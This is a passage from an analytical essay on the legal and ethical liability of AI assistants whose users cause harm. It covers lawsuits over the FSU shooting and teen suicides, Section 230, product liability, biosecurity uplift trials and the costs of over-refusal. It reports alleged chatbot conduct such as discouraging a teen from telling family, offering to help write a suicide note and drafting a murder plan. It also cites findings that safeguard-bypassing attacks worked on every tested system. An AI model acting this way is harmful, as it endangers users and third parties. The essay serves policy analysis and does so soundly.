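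An OpenAI spokesman told the Associated Press that ChatGPT gave factual answers that were widely available from public sources and did not encourage illegal activity. The company says it identified Ikner's account after learning of the shooting and gave the information to police. It later asked the court to dismiss the case, arguing that it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn anyone (Law360, *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*). Joshi replied in October that the First Amendment does not protect OpenAI (Law360, *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*). The court does not appear to have ruled on the motion by early December. A survivor has also sued OpenAI and more than a dozen affiliated companies (Sutton, 2026, *FSU shooting survivor sues OpenAI, claims ChatGPT helped plan fatal campus attack*).

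OpenAI's statement about public sources is the availability argument. It is fairly convincing for the student union, since any student could find out when the building was busy by walking past it a few times. But it doesn't rebut the claim that OpenAI should have alerted someone, because a warning could have been useful even if the answers were public. And as the Justice Department's lawyers argued about bomb-making, public availability doesn't excuse someone who knowingly helps a particular criminal. OpenAI's more important defence is therefore that it did not know.

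### Whether OpenAI had a duty to warn

American law does not usually require people to protect strangers from someone else's crime. The best-known exception comes from *Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California* (1976). A patient had told his psychologist that he planned to kill a young woman, and he later killed her. California's Supreme Court held that a therapist whose patient poses a serious danger to someone must take reasonable steps to protect that person, because of the special relationship between therapist and patient.

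A Florida appeals court refused to impose this duty on psychiatrists in 1991. The state's legislature has since required them to report a threat to the police, but only if it is specific and the psychiatrist judges that the patient apparently means it and could carry it out. Joshi is asking for a broader duty, which would require OpenAI to infer a plan from many messages. She may have a better chance if she argues that the danger came from OpenAI's own product. A manufacturer can owe a duty of care to people it has never dealt with, so she would not need to show that ChatGPT's relationship with Ikner resembled a therapist's with a patient.

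Reason's *Don't Blame ChatGPT for the Florida State Shooting* (2026) argues that the messages were less alarming than Joshi suggests, because most people who contemplate suicide never become mass shooters, and someone who is afraid of school shootings might ask what would happen after one. In October 2025 OpenAI estimated that 0.15 percent of its weekly users had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. With 800 million weekly users, that was about 1.2 million people a week.

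But Joshi's argument depends on a combination of signs, including talk of suicide, interest in earlier shootings, and questions about weapons and a particular building. Far fewer people would show all of them. Reason doubts that ChatGPT could remember Ikner's earlier conversations when he began a new one, but Joshi alleges that its records show it could, according to CyberScoop's *Family of FSU shooting victim sues OpenAI Foundation for negligence*. Evidence from OpenAI could settle the dispute if the case goes ahead.

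The families suing OpenAI over the school shooting in Tumbler Ridge have stronger evidence that the company knew about a danger, because its staff had considered reporting the killer's account months before the attack. However, if courts hold companies liable only for what their employees actually knew, a company could reduce its risk of liability by reviewing fewer conversations. A rule based on what a company should have known would remove that incentive but push companies to read more of users' private messages.

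### Florida's criminal inquiry and civil suit

In April 2026 Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, opened a criminal investigation into OpenAI over the shooting. His office demanded the company's policies and training materials on users who might harm themselves or others, and on cooperating with the police. Uthmeier has said a human in ChatGPT's place would be charged with murder.

This comparison leaves out intent, which would be the hardest thing for prosecutors to prove. An accomplice must normally intend to help with the crime. Courts do not recognise criminal intent in software, and an employee who never saw the conversations could hardly have intended to help Ikner. Prosecutors could not rely on section 842(p), the federal law on bomb-making instructions, because it does not cover ordinary handguns.

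In September Uthmeier proposed criminal penalties for corporations whose chatbots "engage in crimes" (Espy, 2026, *Florida AG proposes criminal penalties for AI companies over chatbot crimes*). The proposal suggests that existing law may not clearly cover what he is investigating. Lawmakers would still have to decide whether a company must know or intend anything before it is guilty.

Florida's civil suit against OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, largely avoids the problem of intent. In its *Complaint* (2026), the Florida Attorney General's Office accuses them of deceptive and unfair business practices and of creating a public nuisance. It alleges that they marketed ChatGPT as safe and reliable while knowing it was dangerous. This claim concerns OpenAI's advertising as well as ChatGPT's answers. A company can be liable for misleading customers about a product even if the First Amendment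 protects all of the product's output, so part of Florida's case could survive a ruling that chatbot answers are speech.

The state expressly limited its claims to Florida law, and in September a federal judge sent the case back to state court (Dickerson, 2026, *Judge sends Fla. OpenAI, Altman suit back to state court*). Later that month Uthmeier asked the court to stop OpenAI from developing models without guardrails supplied by third parties, and from offering ChatGPT to minors (Law360, *Fla. AG Seeks To Put Guardrails On OpenAI's Models*). This request is part of the suit filed in June, according to Rohrer (2026, *AG Uthmeier seeks to prevent OpenAI development with new filing*). OpenAI could argue that such an order would be a prior restraint, because it would stop a future model from producing anything before a court had found its output harmful.

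### Garcia v. Character Technologies

Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old in Florida, killed himself in February 2024 after months of conversations with a chatbot that imitated a character from *Game of Thrones*. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued Character Technologies, the company behind Character.AI, along with its founders and Google. She mainly alleged that the chatbot had drawn her son into an intense and harmful relationship, not that it had taught him anything dangerous. But the case led to an early and much-discussed ruling on whether a chatbot's output is speech.

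The defendants argued that the First Amendment barred all of Garcia's claims. On May 21, 2025, Judge Anne Conway of the federal trial court in Orlando let most of them proceed. She wrote that the defendants had failed to explain why "words strung together by an LLM are speech". (An LLM, or large language model, is the kind of AI that generates a chatbot's text.) She was not prepared to treat the output as speech at that stage, but she left open whether it could be.

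Conway also let claims of negligence and product liability proceed, as Rinkerman (2026) explains in *Allegedly Injurious Chatbot Output In Civil And Criminal Contexts*. The judge found that Garcia had adequately alleged a duty of care, and that Google could be liable as the maker of a component. These rulings did not establish that the chatbot caused Sewell's death.

In July 2025 Conway refused to let the defendants appeal immediately. Character.AI settled several families' lawsuits in January 2026, and Garcia's case ended in a settlement too. As with *Hit Man*, a jury never heard the evidence. No appeals court reviewed Conway's ruling, so other judges are free to disagree with her.

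### Raine v. OpenAI

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, killed himself in April 2025. His parents, Matthew and Maria Raine, sued OpenAI in a San Francisco state court that August. They allege that ChatGPT discussed suicide methods with Adam, discouraged him from confiding in his family and offered to help him write a suicide note. They also allege that OpenAI's systems flagged 377 of his messages for self-harm and that no one intervened.

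OpenAI denied responsibility in November 2025. It said that ChatGPT had directed Adam to seek help more than 100 times, and that he had broken the company's rules by using the service without a parent's consent and evading its safeguards. Both sides' accounts of the conversations could be true, because a chatbot can recommend a helpline and then keep answering. A search engine can also show a helpline notice above its results, but it does not follow the notice with hours of conversation.

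The Raines' case is closer than Garcia's to the disputes over suicide manuals, because the Raines allege that ChatGPT provided information as well as emotional pressure. Their allegation about the flagged messages is also relevant to what OpenAI knew. An automated flag shows that the company had a system that could detect danger, but not that an employee saw the warning. The Raines could still argue that OpenAI was careless to build such a system and do nothing with its results.

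### Whether an assistant's output is speech

The Foundation for Individual Rights and Expression (FIRE), a free speech group, urged Conway to allow the appeal. Its *Proposed Amicus Brief in Support of Appeal* (2025) argued that arranging words into intelligible messages is plainly speech, whatever technology produces them. FIRE said the speech rights belong to the developers, who make expressive choices when they train a model, and to the users, whose prompts shape the answers. It did not claim that a chatbot has rights of its own.

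The argument about users is stronger than the argument about developers. OpenAI's employees did not choose, or even see, most of ChatGPT's answers, so it is hard to call each answer a message from them. But if no output counted as speech, a state could forbid chatbots to discuss abortion or criticise its governor without violating the First Amendment. FIRE also pointed out that people have sued AI developers for defamation, which is a claim about harmful statements. In one such suit, a Georgia judge applied ordinary defamation law to ChatGPT's false statements about a radio host and ruled for OpenAI in May 2025.

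Conway had relied on a 2024 opinion by Justice Amy Coney Barrett about social media. Barrett suggested that the First Amendment might protect an algorithm that carries out its designers' views about which posts to remove, but perhaps not an AI system that makes that judgment itself. FIRE said Conway was wrong to rely on the opinion. A social media company chooses among other people's posts, while a chatbot writes text, which looks more like speech. But an AI company has less control over the wording of a chatbot's answer than an editor has over the wording of a book.

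If courts accept that output is speech, they will still have to decide which exceptions apply. The *Hit Man* ruling allowed damages against a publisher that intended to assist murderers, but Joshi's negligence claim does not require proof that OpenAI wanted anyone to die. She would probably lose a claim based only on ChatGPT's answers if a court treated them like a published book, but she would have a better argument if it treated them as help tailored to the user.

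A later suit alleges such help more directly. The plaintiff claims that ChatGPT fed a North Carolina woman's delusions and wrote a "personalized plan" to help her murder her husband, according to Law360's *ChatGPT Murder Plot*. If that is true, the company could not easily compare the plan to a book she might have bought.

### Whether Section 230 protects AI companies

Section 230, part of a 1996 federal law, prevents courts from treating an online service as the publisher or speaker of information provided by someone else. A person defamed in a Facebook comment can therefore usually sue the commenter but not Facebook. In *Zeran v. America Online* (1997), the Fourth Circuit held that the protection applied even after someone had told the service about a harmful post, and hundreds of courts have followed that ruling.

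The protection does not cover information that the service helped to create. The law defines a content provider as anyone responsible "in whole or in part" for creating or developing the information. When OpenAI's ChatGPT composes a new answer, the company seems at least partly responsible for it. Ron Wyden and Chris Cox, who co-wrote the law, have said that it was not meant to cover generative AI.

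A company could reply that its model learned from other people's writing and was responding to a user's prompt. This argument is reasonable when an assistant quotes a web page, as a search engine does, but much weaker when the assistant combines many sources and adapts them to the user's situation. Human authors also learn from other people's books and are still responsible for what they write.

Companies may also have trouble relying on Section 230 and the First Amendment together. FIRE described a model as transmitting "its developer's expression". If a court agreed, it would have good reason to find that the text did not come from someone else. The Third Circuit used similar reasoning against TikTok in 2024, holding that Section 230 did not protect the app's recommendations because they were the company's own speech. A company could avoid some of this difficulty by relying on its users'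 right to receive information instead of claiming the text as its own.

Character Technologies did not rely on Section 230 when it asked Conway to dismiss Garcia's suit, so her ruling does not address that law. The Supreme Court considered a Section 230 case about YouTube's recommendations in 2023 but decided it on other grounds. At oral argument, Justice Neil Gorsuch suggested that the law would not protect AI-generated text that goes beyond selecting or digesting existing content. His remark has no legal force, but it matches the wording of the statute.

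### Whether an assistant can be a defective product

Product liability would let plaintiffs avoid some of the difficulty of proving what a company knew. Under one common test, a design is defective if it makes the product more dangerous than an ordinary user would expect. Under another, the plaintiff must show that a reasonable alternative design would have reduced the danger. Neither test requires proof that the company intended the harm.

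In the mushroom-guide case, the court refused to treat the ideas in a book as a product but left open the possibility that software could be one. Conway made a similar distinction, allowing Garcia's product claims where they concerned defects in the app rather than the ideas it expressed. One such defect was the app's failure to check users' ages, which it could do without judging what the chatbot said.

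That distinction is harder to apply to Joshi's case. An alarm for dangerous users is a design feature, but it works by interpreting conversations. A court that found ChatGPT defective for lacking an adequate alarm would need some idea of which messages should have set it off. Ordering a company to refuse to answer certain questions would come even closer to regulating ideas.

Federal courts generally do not let plaintiffs use a safeguard that a company added later to prove that the earlier design was defective, because this could make companies afraid to improve safety. Courts may allow it as evidence that a safer design was feasible if the company disputes this. One such safeguard is OpenAI's option, introduced in May 2026, for adults to nominate a trusted contact whom the company may notify if its systems and trained reviewers find a serious risk of self-harm.

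A plaintiff must also prove that the defect caused the harm. Joshi would have to show that the attack would probably not have happened, or would have been less deadly, if ChatGPT had refused to answer or sent an alert. For the alert, that means showing that OpenAI's reviewers would have understood it and reached the police in time, and that the police could have stopped the gunman.

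## Which norms carry over to AI assistants and which fail at scale

Courts may take years to decide what AI companies owe the people their users hurt. Until then, the companies must choose their own rules, and most of the norms they could adopt come from librarians, publishers and officials. Those norms worked under conditions that an AI assistant does not always meet.

| Norm | What made it work | Does an AI assistant meet the condition? | Who disagrees with the norm |
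|---|---|---|---|
| Do not ask why | Most askers were harmless, and librarians could not catch a liar | Yes | Hauptman, who wanted librarians to act on suspicion |
| Act on known intent | The helper had learned one person's plan | Yes, if the user reveals a plan, though perhaps no employee has read it | Supporters of a pure intent standard, which excuses an indifferent helper |
| Rely on availability elsewhere | One more copy of a text added little | For simple facts, but often not for explanations or corrections | Judge Warren, who thought a synthesis of public facts could be dangerous |
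| Treat general publication more leniently than tailored help | The publisher could not see its readers, and one text served thousands | Rarely, because the assistant sees each question and adapts its answer | Judge Luttig, who compared a manual to an instructor in the room |
| Keep requests confidential | Libraries could erase their records | No, because companies store and scan conversations | Families who say OpenAI should have warned someone |
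| Vet the reader | There were few readers and there was time to check them | For small programmes, but not for the public | Kawaoka, who expected a huge administrative burden |
| Prefer later liability to prior restraint | Courts could assess actual harm, and the publisher could pay for it | Yes for most harms, but not for a catastrophe | Judge Warren, and Florida's attorney general |
| Offer help instead of a bare refusal | The offer cost little and required no guess about motives | Yes | Right-to-die campaigners, who say some readers need the method itself |

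### One policy in place of thousands of judgments

Suppose that 1,000,000 people ask an assistant the same dangerous question and 10 of them mean harm. The company uses a screen that catches 90 percent of those 10 and wrongly refuses 5 percent of everyone else. It stops 9 dangerous people, lets 1 get an answer, and turns away about 50,000 harmless people, which is more than 5,500 for each dangerous person it stops.

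If the same proportion of library readers were dangerous, a librarian who hears the question 100 times in a career would have about a 1 in 1,000 chance of meeting a dangerous one, and could reasonably treat every reader as harmless. A company that answers a million people can be almost certain that some of them are dangerous. But that certainty is not in itself a reason to be stricter, because the good and the harm both grow in proportion to the number of askers. If 10,000 librarians are right to answer 100 people each, then one assistant is right to answer the same million people, all else being equal.

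Librarians and AI assistants differ in their pattern of mistakes. Suppose each librarian wrongly refuses 5 percent of honest readers, independently of the others. Readers who are refused can try another library, and only 1 in 8,000 would be refused three times in a row. Bombers can also keep trying. If each librarian independently stops 90 percent of them, a bomber who asks ten librarians has about a 65 percent chance of finding one who will help. Real librarians' judgments are not fully independent, because they share training and a code of ethics, and none of the 13 librarians Hauptman asked refused him.

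When one policy governs every conversation, its mistakes recur wherever people use the assistant. If it misjudges an honest person's question, that person will probably get the same refusal tomorrow, and so will everyone else who asks it. A gap in the policy is also open to everyone who finds it. In every system they had tested, researchers at the UK's AI Security Institute found an attack that worked on many kinds of forbidden request, according to the institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*. Finding one took an expert ten minutes for one model and more than seven hours for another released six months later. The defences had improved a great deal, but a determined group could still put in those hours and share the attack they found.

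An AI company's mistake can also affect far more requests than a librarian could ever handle. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, reported that the filters were off for 11 months. The danger was probably limited because the users were contractors and not the general public. A company that notices an error can usually correct it for everyone at once, which a publisher can't do with books it has already sold.

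An assistant can also keep helping after its first answer by explaining what went wrong, whereas the reader of a bad manual has to notice its mistakes alone. AISI found that AI models can write a laboratory procedure in seconds and suit it to the reader's level of knowledge, while a human expert needs several hours. On questions about experiments that had gone wrong, the best models scored almost 90 percent higher than human experts.

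### Weighing the harm against the benefit

A simple rule shows how these considerations combine. The company should refuse when

p × u × H > (1 − p) × B

Here p is the base rate, u is how much the answer raises a dangerous person's chance of success, H is the harm if that person succeeds, and B is the answer's benefit to an honest asker. The left side is the expected harm from answering one person, and the right side is the expected benefit.

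Suppose p is again 0.00001, or 10 in a million, and B is 1. Let u be 0.001, so that the answer adds a tenth of a percentage point to the chance of success. If H is 10 million, the expected harm is 0.1, well below the benefit of about 1, and the company should answer. If H is 10 billion, the expected harm is 100 and the company should refuse. If each unit were worth a dollar, 10 million would be close to the value American regulators put on preventing one death, and 10 billion would represent roughly a thousand deaths.

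In this example, refusing is right when the harm exceeds about 100 million. Nobody knows p or u precisely, and how much error the decision can tolerate depends on the size of the harm. In the 10 billion case, refusing would still be right if p multiplied by u were almost 100 times smaller than assumed. In the 10 million case, the decision would reverse if the product were about ten times larger. The rule supports Judge Warren's ban on the hydrogen bomb article only if p and u were not too small.

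A stated plan changes the calculation far more than a suspicious tone does. If half the people who announce a particular plan mean it, p is 0.5, and the dividing line falls from 100 million to 1,000, so the norm of acting on known intent carries over well. Once a user has described a plan to commit a crime, even a fairly minor one, the company can refuse to help without refusing the same facts to everyone else.

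The rule as written compares only a full answer with a refusal, but an assistant can also give a partial answer. If H is 1 billion, a full answer has an expected harm of 10 and a benefit of about 1. A general overview that gives a dangerous person only a hundredth of the help, but keeps 60 percent of the benefit, has an expected harm of 0.1 and a benefit of 0.6, so it is better than either a full answer or a refusal. If H is 10 billion, the overview's expected harm rises to 1, and a refusal is better. OpenAI's safe completions apply much the same reasoning, but it works only if the dangerous details can be separated from the useful ones, and Volokh pointed out that they often can't be.

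The formula also shows a weakness in the availability argument. If a dangerous person can easily find the information elsewhere, u is small. But an honest person can find it there too, so B, the added benefit of this answer, is also small. A company that defends an answer by saying the information is in the public library has shown that refusing would have prevented little harm, but also that it would have deprived honest users of little.

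### Testing the availability argument

Researchers have tested the availability argument by giving some novices an AI assistant and others only the internet.

The early results supported the argument. The review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) describes two trials of older models. OpenAI tested 100 people and found at most a mild improvement in their answers about creating biological threats, and the improvement could have been chance. RAND found no significant difference in the quality of attack plans.

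Later models helped much more with work on a computer. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave 57 novices difficult biology problems from eight sets of tests, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Novices using AI were about four times as accurate as those with only the internet, with a plausible range of 2.6 to 6.9 times. They also beat experts working without AI on three of the four sets with expert scores, though the novices had an advantage because the experts had only 15 to 30 minutes per question. The AI models often did better alone than the novices using them, which suggests that more skilful users would have gained more. Almost 90 percent of participants said they had little difficulty getting information relevant to misuse, despite the models' safeguards.

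AISI found a similar effect when non-experts wrote procedures for recovering a virus in a laboratory. Their odds of producing a feasible one were 4.7 times as high with AI as with the internet alone. This is a ratio of odds, not of success rates, so if 20 percent had succeeded without AI, for instance, it would imply that about 54 percent succeeded with it.

Writing a procedure is still easier than carrying it out. In early 2025, OpenAI's o3 outscored 94 percent of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties, according to METR (2026), a group that evaluates AI models. But nobody knew whether a novice could use such advice to do the work in a laboratory.

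In the summer of 2025, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues randomly assigned 153 novices, mostly undergraduates, to use either AI models and the internet or the internet alone (*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, 2026). For eight weeks the participants worked without human guidance on tasks that together resembled building a virus from its genetic sequence. Four of the 77 people with AI completed the core tasks (5.2 percent), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6 percent). Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model.

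This surprised forecasters and experts. Before the trial, Parry, Williams and colleagues surveyed 77 skilled forecasters, biosecurity specialists and virologists, who predicted that 27 percent of the AI group and 12 percent of the internet group would finish (*How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*).

The result supports the availability argument less than it appears to. So few people finished that the trial had only about a 36 percent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. When Hong and colleagues combined all the tasks, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a range from 0.74 to 2.62. The AI group also did better at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps tracked. The trial therefore probably rules out a very large effect for those models and users, but not a moderate one.

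In November 2026, researchers at RAND and the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio found another reason for caution. In *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans examined a task in which participants had to choose the right pieces of DNA before starting the physical work. The original analysis had counted 56 people in the AI group as choosing correctly, but lab notebooks showed that only 29 had used both the right pieces and the right method. Of those 29, 12 succeeded. Many participants had therefore failed before their manual skills mattered, often after bad advice from a model. The 2026 models that the researchers tried no longer made these mistakes, so a new trial would likely find a larger effect, though only running one would show how large.

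How much an AI model helps also depends on the subject. In *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models*, Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues (2026) asked 527 non-experts to plan imaginary attacks with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, using either an unreleased AI model or an ordinary search engine. Specialists scored the plans without knowing which tool each person had used. The model met the study's threshold for substantial help only with radiological weapons. The threshold was demanding, since the help had to appear both when people wrote a plan from scratch and when they revised one. The study's Amazon researchers report that more training and stricter filters brought the model below the threshold before its release. Nobody carried out the plans, so the scores are expert opinions about what might have worked.

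GovAI's *Five lessons from having helped run an AI-Biology RCT* acknowledges that it isn't clear whether controlled trials overstate or understate the effect outside the laboratory. A real attacker would have more time and motivation than a paid student, but would also have to obtain equipment and avoid the police. Still, the trials together make it hard to defend the availability argument as a general claim about AI assistants. The argument holds for facts such as a building's opening hours or the volume of a sphere, but an assistant can help with analysis and planning in biology a good deal more than a search engine can, and the companies have released stronger models since the trials.

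### Whether attackers or defenders gain more

An answer that significantly helps someone do harm may also help others protect themselves. *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (Shevlane and Dafoe, 2020) sets out a way to judge which effect is stronger. It concerns the publication of AI research and was written after OpenAI delayed releasing GPT-2, an early text generator, for fear that people would use it to produce fake news.

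In their framework, publication helps attackers less if they would have found the knowledge anyway, or if they cannot understand and apply it. It helps defenders more if an effective defence exists and is easy to spread. Software flaws often have such a defence, because programmers can usually write a fix within weeks and automatic updates deliver it to users. The case for publishing is much weaker for locks. In 2003 a researcher published a way to derive a building's master key from one of its ordinary keys. The only complete remedy was to stop using master keys, which meant changing locks by hand in buildings around the world.

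Shevlane and Dafoe thought that knowledge of how to make viruses or nuclear weapons could favour attackers, because some pathogens have no vaccine and a centrifuge design doesn't help anyone defend against a nuclear attack. They warned AI researchers against borrowing the habits of computer security, where openness has an unusually good record.

One useful idea for AI assistants is that publication most helps people in a "Goldilocks zone", who are capable enough to use the knowledge but not to discover it themselves. People below that zone can't follow a book on the subject, but an assistant that explains each step and corrects mistakes can make some of them capable enough to use the knowledge. A subject that was fairly safe to publish in 1980 could therefore be more dangerous for an assistant to teach.

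Shevlane and Dafoe also rejected the excuse that another researcher will soon publish the same thing. They thought researchers should ask "what decision would I want rolled out across the whole field?" This is a demanding standard, since a company that refuses while its rivals answer may lose customers and prevent very little. It makes most sense when a few companies are ahead of the rest and watch each other's policies, and less sense once someone has released an equally capable open-weight model. AISI argues that safeguards on the most capable models are worthwhile even though others will eventually catch up, because the delay gives defenders time to prepare.

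The framework deliberately counts security as the only benefit. It gives no weight to a student who wants to understand a disease unless the student later helps defend against an attack. Questions about a subject can therefore be worth answering even if the subject favours attackers on balance, provided the possible harm is limited and many people learn something useful.

### Motives, identities and records

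The librarians' reason for not asking why someone wants information applies even more strongly to an assistant, which usually can't see the person. If an assistant does ask, it should use the answer to work out what the user needs, as in a reference interview, and treat it as only weak evidence that the user is safe.

Checking identities catches some lies, but it can't reveal what a person with real credentials intends. In September 2026 Anthropic reported that it had blocked users whose work could have supported biological weapons, and CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI* described them as scientists. One request was for help writing a grant application for research that would have made a mosquito-borne virus spread more easily and evade immunity, according to Ortutay (2026) in *Anthropic says it blocked misuse of its AI*.

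A terrorist would be unlikely to need a grant application, since applying means letting a funder examine the plan. The applicant may have been a legitimate researcher proposing work that many governments would consider too risky. Blocking the request could still have been right, because a dangerous virus can escape from a laboratory whose staff mean no harm. But that was a judgment about the research, and checking the applicant's employer would not have settled it. Vetting therefore works best when combined with limits on what even approved users can get and monitoring of how they behave.

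That kind of monitoring conflicts with confidentiality. A company that deleted every conversation immediately would have trouble noticing a user who spread a dangerous project over several weeks. Keeping these records makes a warning possible, but it also creates the "suspect lists" that librarians feared in 1970.

The screen in the earlier illustration shows why a company shouldn't report everyone it refuses. The police would receive the names of about 50,000 harmless people along with 9 dangerous ones. Reporting needs much stronger evidence than refusing, because a wrongful report could bring armed officers to someone's door, while a wrongful refusal denies them an answer. A specific threat against a named person, with a date, would justify a report, much as the note about President Reagan justified Marie Bruce's call to the FBI. Companies can keep the rest of the librarians' norm by otherwise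 giving conversations to the authorities only under a legal order, and by deleting them when they are no longer needed for safety.

### Answers that resemble advice

American law treats publishers more leniently than advisers, largely because publishers don't know their readers. AI companies would like the same leniency for their assistants, and it is justified for some answers. An assistant that gives a million people roughly the same explanation of how controlled demolition works is serving the same function as an encyclopedia.

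An assistant's answer stops resembling a publication when the user supplies a target, a set of materials or an account of what went wrong last time. Unlike *Hit Man*, an assistant can answer follow-up questions for hours. It would be reasonable to judge its replies by how much they depend on the user's circumstances, instead of treating them all as publications or all as advice. A company could then let its assistant explain demolition to anyone but not apply the explanation to a particular house. Bunge drew nearly the same line for librarians, but his reason was that they lack expertise, which an assistant often has.

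Courts prefer to impose liability after publication rather than block it in advance. For most harms, that preference should carry over to AI assistants, since large AI companies are easy to find and have money to pay damages. But the threat of damages could make the companies too cautious, as Volokh feared for publishers, because a murder victim's family may sue over an answer, while hardly any of the 50,000 people turned away would sue over a refusal.

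No company could compensate the victims of an engineered pandemic, so the threat of damages is too weak to prevent one. Companies already block some answers before users see them. This isn't prior restraint in the legal sense when a company chooses to do it, but it could be if a government ordered it. The court that banned Morland's article could read the text first, but an order to block a whole subject would cover answers that no model has written yet, which makes it harder for a judge to keep the order narrow.

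### How one refusal rule can close a subject

Scale can be an argument for openness, although it is usually an argument for caution. A cautious rule in a popular assistant closes a subject to everyone who relies on that assistant, whereas a cautious librarian closes it only to the readers at one desk. The rule is also likely to exclude the same people each time. The 50,000 harmless people in the illustration could include nearly every toxicology student who asks the question in technical language, rather than being a random 5 percent.

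Researchers have studied a similar problem in hiring and lending, called algorithmic monoculture, which arises when many decision-makers use the same system or systems with shared parts. *Picking on the Same Person* (Bommasani, 2022) examined whether the same people then get bad results from all of them. Sharing training data reliably made this more common. Results were mixed when the systems were adapted from one underlying model, so products built on the same assistant may not all refuse the same people. *Algorithmic Pluralism* (2023) describes the danger as a severe bottleneck, in which people rejected by a common system lose many opportunities at once.

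Better accuracy doesn't necessarily solve the problem. *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (2021) models two competing firms that can each use their own judgment or adopt a more accurate shared algorithm. Adopting the algorithm can leave the firms worse off overall, even when nothing unexpected happens. This result may not transfer well to AI assistants, because the firms compete for the best applicants, while answering one user doesn't leave fewer answers for others. The concern that the same people will be excluded repeatedly transfers better.

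*Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (2026) is more sceptical that a shared algorithm raises the risk of systematic exclusion. It also finds that people's ability to influence the outcome counts for monoculture in some respects and against it in others. For example, a single system may be easier to game. A predictable rule for dangerous questions would help the toxicology student learn how to ask, but it would also help an attacker learn how to disguise a request.

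An assistant is rarely the only source. A student who is refused can still go to a textbook or a professor, and the refusal does much less damage if the assistant suggests where to look. The argument for openness is strongest for people who have no professor to ask and for subjects that competing assistants all refuse to discuss. It would become stronger if people stopped using other sources and libraries stopped buying the books.

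Companies could reduce the harm from mistaken refusals by publishing their rules, tracking whom they wrongly refuse and letting those people appeal. They could also adopt different rules from one another, so that a user whom one assistant wrongly refuses can try another. But an attacker could do the same. For a weapon that could kill thousands, one helpful assistant might be enough, so uniform refusals are justified even though they also block some honest users. For lock-picking or household chemistry, an attacker who finds a more permissive assistant can do only limited damage, so varied rules are better, because they protect users from any one company's mistakes.
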